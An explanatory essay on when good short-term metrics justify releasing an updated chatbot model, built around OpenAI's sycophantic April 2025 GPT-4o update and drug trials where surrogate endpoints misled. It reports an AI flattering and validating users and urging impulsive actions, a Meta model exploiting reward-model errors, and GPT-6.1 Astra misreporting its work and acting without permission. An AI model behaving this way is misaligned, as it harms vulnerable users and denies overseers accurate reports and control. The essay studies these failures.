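# When Favorable Short-Term Metrics Should Not License Deploying an Updated AI Model

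## How an updated AI model is approved for release, and what its metrics measure

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the underlying model several times a year. Before each replacement, someone at the company compares the new version with the current one and decides whether to release it. Much of the evidence comes from quick measurements: scores on test questions, users' ratings of single replies, and how many test users return within about a week. But people also ask chatbots about their relationships, health and hard decisions, and the effects of those replies may take months to appear. Medicine has long faced a similar problem, since a drug trial can measure blood pressure in weeks but may need years to count strokes and deaths.

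### What changes in an update

An update is a changed version of a deployed AI model that its developer proposes as a replacement. Most of the change happens in post-training, the stage in which developers shape the responses of a model already trained on a large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT as of May 2025. In the year after GPT-4o was added to ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to the model that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers first trained the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published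 description of intended behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users liked the answers. The weight given to each signal shaped how the model behaved.

An update usually combines several changes. Teams at OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it as a whole. The checks on the combined model are important because adjustments that do well separately may not do well together.

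### The checks before release

OpenAI listed four kinds of check. Offline evaluations score a model on a fixed set of tasks or prompts, without live users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. In hands-on testing, experienced staff spent significant time talking with the new model to judge whether it felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledged that they involved taste. Safety evaluations could block a release, but the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. The company also tested answers about suicide and health, and it used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. The last check was a small A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one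 and compares measured outcomes.

OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, as described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate emotional reliance score for users under 18, along with alignment evaluations that can block even internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

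The newer emotional reliance tests are still offline evaluations of a model's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 97% compliant with the company's written standard, compared with 50% for the previous version. This is a large change in the model's replies, but finding out whether users became less dependent would require following up with them. The standard is also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

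Companies run several checks because each one misses some problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots, which let people talk with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In offline testing of the twelfth version, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which reply people will prefer) rated the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic. In the live test, the number of people using the chatbot barely changed, and the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and from then on it treated unusually high predicted win rates as a warning.

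A/B tests can also miss faults. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an updated coding model that wrote the right code but inserted it one or a few lines away from where it belonged. Team members noticed this while using the model themselves; neither the offline benchmarks nor the live experiments had captured it. The team then collected such failures into a small test set, which later had 19 cases, and used it to screen candidate models before moving on to longer benchmarks, internal use and a live experiment.

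The same team accepts a candidate only if it delivers the intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in its guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse. Even then, the team may delay release, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real decline.

### What an A/B test can establish

Random assignment allows an A/B test to estimate an update's causal effect. Suppose the company logs an outcome Y, such as the number of days a person uses the chatbot. Each user has two possible values, Y(1) with the new version and Y(0) with the old, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Because versions are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else. The difference between their mean outcomes therefore estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which is the update's average causal effect on Y for the users in the test, during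 the test.

The test period is short, typically three days to three months depending on the product, according to a review of practice at 15 online platforms in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). An earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The Copilot experiments lasted 5 to 14 days, and Meta's lasted 7.

Meta's measures show how much depends on the definition of the outcome. Nie and colleagues use two. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in a group. Engagement depth is the total amount of use, averaged only over users who were active at all. For both, the result is a percentage:

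lift = 100 × (mean in test group ÷ mean in control group − 1)

Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after launch raised both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. If the periods are days and the average control user was active on two days out of seven, an 8.8% increase in breadth would raise that average to about 2.18 days.

Depth is harder to interpret, because the update itself can change who counts as active. Suppose the control and test groups each have 100 people. In the control group, 50 people send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. In the test group, 50 people also send 20 messages each, but the new version attracts 10 more who send 2 each. Depth falls to 17, a drop of 15%, although nobody used the product less. Randomization ensures a fair comparison between whole groups, but not between subsets that the treatment has helped to select.

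An A/B test also leaves out whatever happens after it ends and whatever the company does not log. A short test can miss people too, because heavy users are more likely to turn up while it runs, and someone who is away that week does not enter it. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias. Per-user measures omit effects on third parties, such as the partner of someone who asks for relationship advice.

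An average metric can miss harm to a small group of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a test group of 100,000, that would be about 150 people. If an update hurt them enough that they all left, the overall return rate would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points. If half of all users return, the standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.22 points, so the loss would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. If the update deepened their attachment instead, they might come back more often, which would slightly improve the metric. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on live usage data alone because such conversations are rare.

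### What use and ratings measure

Companies mostly log two types of outcome in these tests. Engagement metrics, such as daily return rate or time spent, measure use. Preference metrics, such as thumbs-up ratings or choices between two replies shown side by side, measure what users say they like. ChatGPT's A/B tests in May 2025 used both.

Whether an engagement metric rises or falls does not establish whether a change is good. Nie and colleagues treat a user's decision to keep chatting within ten minutes as a sign of a satisfying reply, which is reasonable enough for a product that people use for entertainment. Three months after the May 2025 account, OpenAI took nearly the opposite view in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that less time spent in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company said it instead paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly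 or monthly, because a return shows that the product is useful enough to come back to.

Whether users return is probably a better measure of a general assistant than how many minutes they spend with it, but OpenAI's reasoning has a gap. The company argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want more of it and will keep subscribing. Even if that is true, a version that brings people back has not necessarily helped them, because habit, loneliness and flattery can also bring people back.

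Preference metrics have a similar limit, and its size depends on the task. A programmer who accepts a suggestion can soon run the code, and the Copilot team counts how many accepted characters remain after five minutes. But someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about a quarrel rates the advice before acting on it.

### Wellbeing and surrogate endpoints

Wellbeing means how a person's life goes over weeks or longer, as distinct from momentary satisfaction with a reply. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition and argue that chatbot providers should offer an optional mode built for users' long-term interests. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the comforting answer ("they're probably just busy") would win a comparison with a blunter one, and none of the answers has to be wrong.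 Over some weeks, though, the answers together can delay an honest look at the situation.

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for a person and divides theories of it into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who stated it in 1984. Hedonist theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, while desire theories hold that it is the one that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Accounts of wellbeing as flourishing, which go back to Aristotle, are often considered close to objective list theories.

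A company can doubt its metrics without settling this dispute. A thumbs-up expresses a preference, so it seems to fit the desire theory best, but Parfit's version concerns a person's desires throughout life, and the rating records one of them at one moment. A hedonist would count the pleasure of a flattering reply and subtract any unhappiness that followed. The theories matter more when researchers choose what to measure instead. Anderson and colleagues suggest follow-ups days or weeks later, with established questionnaires on life satisfaction and flourishing and direct questions about regret or progress toward a goal.

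Such follow-ups are slow, so medical researchers sometimes judge an intervention by a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or cheaper measurement that they use in place of the target outcome. The target outcome is the result that the decision is meant to improve. A familiar and harmless example is blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and drugs that lower it have prevented strokes. A trial of a few months can therefore show that a new drug of a well-understood type works, whereas a trial that counted strokes might need thousands of patients and several years. The substitution rests on evidence from earlier trials, and statisticians have developed formal criteria for judging such substitutions.

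If a company releases a chatbot update because more test users came back, and justifies the release by saying the update will benefit users, it is using the return rate as a surrogate endpoint for wellbeing, even if no one there uses that term.

### Two separate inferences

A release decision of this sort rests on two inferences. The first is that short-term use predicts long-term use, so people who came back more often this week will still be doing so in six months. The second is that use or liking indicates wellbeing, so people who come back, or who say they like the replies, are better off for it.

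Online platforms have studied how to predict long-term use from short-term metrics for years, because their income depends on it. In Sigerson and colleagues' work, the standard problem is to predict a change's effect on daily active users six months later from seven days of clicks, comments and return visits. They note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. Daily active users is a business outcome. A company that could predict six-month use perfectly from the first week would know a great deal about its revenue, but not whether its users' lives had improved. Similarly, heavy smoking this month is a good predictor of smoking next year, but it isn't evidence that smoking is good for the smoker.

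Inferring users' wellbeing from engagement metrics requires evidence from studies that measure how people are doing as well as what they click. How much evidence is needed depends on how the model is used. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarizing and looking things up, where the user can judge the result at once, but object to it for emotional support and life advice. A general chatbot does all of these with one model, and its overall return rate combines them.

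Delaying an update can also harm users. The GPT-5 update that OpenAI described in October 2025 cut replies that fell short of the company's standard in mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. A six-month study of wellbeing before release would have left users with the worse version during that time. Six months earlier, the company had mistakenly released a GPT-4o update on the basis of good metrics, and it withdrew the update within days. When are favorable short-term metrics enough to release an update, and when should a company wait or refuse despite them?

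## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after it did well in offline evaluations and an A/B test. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the new version was noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when the evidence does not warrant it. OpenAI said the update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

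OpenAI gave its account of the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of April 29, and in a longer post-mortem published on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave another in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, written for The New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ about what the testers warned of and what the rollback fixed.

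### How OpenAI built and chose the update

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

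OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the post-mortem reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly said that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) inferred from outside the company that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o had learned to exploit it.

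The newspaper account also describes how OpenAI picked this version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

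OpenAI's post-mortem says that the people who tried the model seemed to like it, but it does not mention return rates for this update. The claim that daily return rose therefore rests on the four employees' account, and neither source gives the size of any effect.

Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees, partly because people who train model behavior at the leading companies told him they weren't thinking about retention. That may well be true of the trainers, but a company that picks the candidate model with the best return rate is selecting for retention even if nobody trained for it.

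### The testers' warning and the decision to launch

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release evaluation that tracked it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

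Sycophancy tests would have helped only if they had caught the fault. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, the former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing questions whether they would have, and asks what the tests would have shown if the company had run them.

According to OpenAI, some hands-on testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

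Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts may be compatible, since people can discuss a problem on Slack without entering it in a formal test report. But the difference matters when judging the decision. A manager who hears only that a model feels slightly off has little evidence to weigh against an experiment's results. If the complaint is that the model flatters people, the manager can have someone score a few hundred replies for flattery before launch.

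OpenAI launched HH because users who had tried it responded positively, and a week later said this had been the wrong call. Lambert finds the choice easy to understand. Such a review covers perhaps hundreds of signals, and nearly all of them looked good. Engineers are also used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. But good scores provide no evidence about sycophancy if none of them measures it.

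### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Complaints started right away. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

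OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account fully explains why people in the A/B test liked a version that others criticized so quickly. The test averaged over everyone in it, whereas the complaints came from the company's most vocal users, so most people may have gone on liking HH. Users may also have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it after a few days. That would fit the statement of April 29, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with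 ChatGPT change over time. No published data distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the rollback was an incomplete remedy

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, which the company had released in late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

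The rollback therefore removed only the most recent increase in sycophancy. A/B tests have a related weakness, because if the current version already flatters people, even a test that measures flattery will show only how much the update adds. Several small increases could each look acceptable and still add up to a large one.

Later measurements suggest that the problem persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, says that the company had adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, and that such adjustments affect a model's replies less than changes in post-training. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5, by 69% among free users and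 75% among paying users.

These figures are relative, and the GPT-4o version in the comparison may not have been exactly GG. Still, they indicate that more than three months after the rollback, OpenAI could make a considerably less sycophantic model than the one ChatGPT used by default.

### Reported harms

Most of the reported harm to users dates from this longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in November 2025 that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. At the time, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, including one filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. The reporters write that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI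 acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, a month before HH came out, and HH was in general use for only about four days, so these cases as a group can't be attributed to HH. They also don't establish how much any version of ChatGPT contributed, because the lawsuits make legal claims and the newspaper's collection of cases has no comparison group. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by that autumn, and some of them would have had crises whichever version they used.

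Altman thought serious problems could arise for a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The company could not have settled the question from its own monitoring that spring, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

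### What OpenAI promised

In the post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI committed itself to these changes:

- approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch, with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking it
- block a launch on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when metrics such as A/B results look good
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
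- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and comment on it before launch
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve the other offline evaluations and the A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The commitment to block launches on qualitative signals matters most here because it reverses the choice the company made in April. Three days earlier, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That promise, which the later list does not repeat, would have come closer to measuring wellbeing than anything on the list. The April statement also promised a choice of default personalities, which ChatGPT offered by that autumn.

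### What has changed since

The clearest progress is in testing. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. For GPT-5, it addressed this directly by scoring a random sample of replies from the live test for sycophancy. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement on its own evaluations is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

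The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, describes a harder version of the emotional reliance and mental health tests OpenAI had added the year before. A simulated user responds to the model's replies over many exchanges, and evaluators check every reply instead of only the last one. This can catch faults that build up gradually, which a test of single replies may miss. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card also covers hallucination and deception, two of the behaviors the company had promised to treat as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

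Sycophancy gets less attention than some other risks. The seven main points of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra deal with matters such as cyberattacks, misuse, monitoring and high-risk conversations, and none mentions sycophancy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers catastrophic risks as defined in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and systemic risks as defined in the EU AI Act. An update that made ChatGPT somewhat more flattering would probably fall outside the framework.

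There is less evidence on whether OpenAI will refuse to launch a model that users like. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026 but canceled. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was less prone to laziness than before, but it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

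This shows that bad behavior can now stop a launch, even for a model that has improved in other ways. It does not show that testers' impressions can stop one, because the company had test scores to support its decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Neither article mentions A/B results. Jackson also objects that a private company should not make such decisions.

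In another case, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned "adult mode" to wait for long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarizes a March 2026 Financial Times report. However, this was a new feature rather than a model update, and employees and investors had already raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence.

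As of December 2026, no publicly known case exactly matches the situation the promise covers, in which A/B results are good and the only objection is testers' unease. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that OpenAI has broken the promise, because companies rarely announce the candidates they reject during testing. But the pressure to favor usage metrics continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025 and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

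### What one case can establish

OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though it had done well on offline evaluations and preference metrics, and apparently on daily return. Good results on these measures are therefore not enough by themselves to justify deployment. This episode does not show how often such results mislead. Altman's remark suggests that at least two GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, but the company has not published a comparable assessment of the others.

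The case is even less informative about how often the testers' objections are right. To find that out, someone would have to record their verdicts on many updates before release and then see how each update turned out. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates with good metrics are bad, and that testers object to 8 of those 10. If they also object to 9 of the 90 good updates, 8 of their 17 objections are right, or about 47%. If they instead object to 36 of the good updates, only 8 of 44 are right, or about 18%. The April 2025 case is consistent with either figure.

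Lambert writes that odd-seeming models are common during development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, or whether anything is. Some of the testers' objections may therefore be false alarms. The public record probably makes testers look more reliable than they are, because a company that ignores a mistaken objection has no failure to explain afterward. It is also unclear whether anyone objected to GG before its release in March. If nobody did, the testers missed a version that Altman later counted among the sycophantic ones.

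OpenAI judged HH by its replies and by users' complaints. The company has not reported whether people given HH fared better or worse over the following weeks than people given the older version. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the metrics missed a fault in the model's behavior, but only indirect evidence that they favored a version that was worse for users' wellbeing. Some drug trials provide more direct evidence about surrogate endpoints, because researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to a drug that improved the endpoint, and then counted the deaths in each group.

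## Drug trials in which surrogate endpoints failed, held or missed a benefit

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) explains the reasoning. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. This commonly causes ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, contracts before it has filled. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills the patient unless an electric shock stops it.

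Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that heart attack survivors with more frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped. Several drugs reliably suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

Not every expert accepted this. Leefmann relies on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who describes a conference that drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organized to decide whether approval trials should count deaths or extra beats. Most speakers favored extra beats, which made trials cheaper, and Holman says the chair, who had industry support, prevented critical discussion. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA accepted the surrogate,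 although several of its staff said suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit.

Flecainide came onto the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but Maloney writes that doctors also commonly used them for benign extra beats. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

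There had been some warnings. A 1983 systematic review found no evidence that drugs of this general kind reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a close relative of flecainide, 9 of 49 patients on the drug died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. They did not publish the results until 1993 because the manufacturer had dropped the drug for commercial reasons, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

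The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. The patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable monitor to check whether the extra beats subsided. The beats subsided in 75% of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989. Only these patients entered the main experiment, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which.

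This was an unusually direct test of the surrogate, because everyone in the drug group had already shown the desired improvement in it. In April 1989, the trial's safety board found so many more deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide that the investigators stopped that part of the trial. They published the figures that August in a *Preliminary report* (1989). The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, 755 on one of the two drugs and 743 on placebo, with an average follow-up of ten months.

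| Analysis | Outcome | Drug | Placebo | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, 1,455 patients | All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Preliminary, 1,455 patients | Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Final, 1,498 patients | All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
| Final, 1,498 patients | Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | 2.6 |

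Later accounts often quote the preliminary ratios of 2.5 and 3.6 as if they described all 1,498 patients, and the 3.6 as if it counted only deaths. The final total reported in Journal Watch (1991) is slightly less extreme but leads to the same conclusion. Moricizine did no better when the investigators later tested it separately.

Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which an intervention improves a surrogate that is positively linked to the target outcome, but the target outcome gets worse. In CAST, ordinary monitoring for side effects might not have revealed the problem either. The two groups differed in deaths, but fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and nonfatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both.

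The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* compared the deaths to American combat losses in Korea or Vietnam, and *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues checked such claims against US coronary death rates from 1982 to 1991 in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). The rate fell steadily throughout, with no bump as sales of the drugs rose and then dropped by 75% after CAST. They concluded that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been visible in these rates.

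A rough calculation shows why the two sides could disagree. If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk of death seen in CAST, about 4.7 percentage points over ten months, about 9,400 more of them would have died. But many users had different heart conditions from the trial's patients and may have been at less risk. A few thousand extra deaths could also go unnoticed in a national death rate.

In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept CAST's result but argue that doctors have applied it too broadly. Most of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and many had weakened hearts or blocked arteries that no one had reopened. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, in patients without significant structural heart disease.

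### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and similar particles. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) traces interest in such drugs to 1990, when researchers in Japan described people who lacked the protein and had very high HDL and somewhat low LDL.

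The main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and the investigators randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes looked favorable, but 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the other group, and the investigators ended the trial early. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, were also more common in the torcetrapib group, at 6.2% compared with 5.0%.

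Torcetrapib also had the unintended effects of raising systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increasing aldosterone, a hormone that affects blood pressure and salt balance. The rise in blood pressure does not easily explain the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. The investigators could not establish the cause of the deaths.

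*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a later review, argues that unintended effects cannot be the whole explanation. If the large rise in HDL and the fall in LDL had protected patients as much as expected, torcetrapib's harmful effects would have had to be enormous to outweigh that benefit and increase deaths. It is more plausible that raising HDL did little good. Results from the three other drugs of this type that reached large trials support this view.

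| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL or related cholesterol | Main cardiovascular outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | up 72% | LDL down 25% | 25% higher rate |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | up about 25% | none | no significant difference (8.3% and 8.0%) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | up 132% | LDL down 37%, though probably nearer 19% | no significant difference (12.9% and 12.8%) |
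| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | doubled | non-HDL cholesterol down 17 mg/dl | 9% fewer events over four years |

Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL without preventing cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib did prevent some, but Armitage and colleagues find that genetic variants in CETP lower heart risk only if they also reduce LDL-type particles, so the benefit probably came from reducing those particles. It therefore seems that torcetrapib's effect on HDL did not help patients and that something else about the drug harmed them.

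### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

The FDA approved rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes in 1999, and European regulators followed in 2000, after short trials in which it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. People with diabetes have a high risk of heart disease, so the drug's effect on the heart mattered, but the trials were too short to show whether it was helpful or harmful.

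In 2007, a pooled analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (confidence interval 3% to 98%). Most of the trials were short and were not designed to count heart attacks. A larger trial, RECORD, began in 2001 and reported its final results in 2009. It followed 4,447 patients for about six years, comparing rosiglitazone plus a standard diabetes drug with a combination of standard drugs. According to the summary in *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022), rosiglitazone did not reduce cardiovascular risk and was associated with more hospital stays for heart failure and possibly with more heart attacks.

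Heart failure is the better-established harm. Whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks is disputed, partly because patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking it, which could have affected how they reported events. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, but the FDA kept it available in the United States under tight restrictions, so Ciani and colleagues' statement that it left the market that year is true only of Europe. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after independent experts reexamined the RECORD data and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard drugs, and removed the rest in 2015.

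Rosiglitazone is therefore a weaker example than CAST of a drug that killed people while improving a surrogate. It is still a good example of a surrogate's limits, because doctors cared about heart attacks, and after several years of good HbA1c results regulators could not tell whether the drug made them more or less likely.

In *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Fleming and Powers (2012) class HbA1c as a validated surrogate for the long-term damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels, which can harm the eyes and kidneys. But in ACCORD, another large diabetes trial, a more aggressive treatment strategy lowered HbA1c by a further percentage point and increased deaths. This blood test can therefore be a good guide to small-vessel damage but a bad guide to the risk of death in the same patients.

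### Larger effects in trials that use surrogates

Three well-known failures can't show how often surrogates mislead, because people write more about drugs that went wrong than about drugs that worked as expected. Ciani and colleagues cite a broader comparison. In trials whose main outcome was a surrogate, the odds ratio in favor of treatment was on average 1.46 times as large as in trials whose main outcome was something patients experience, such as death or quality of life. If trials measuring patient outcomes found an odds ratio of 1.20, trials with surrogates would typically find about 1.75.

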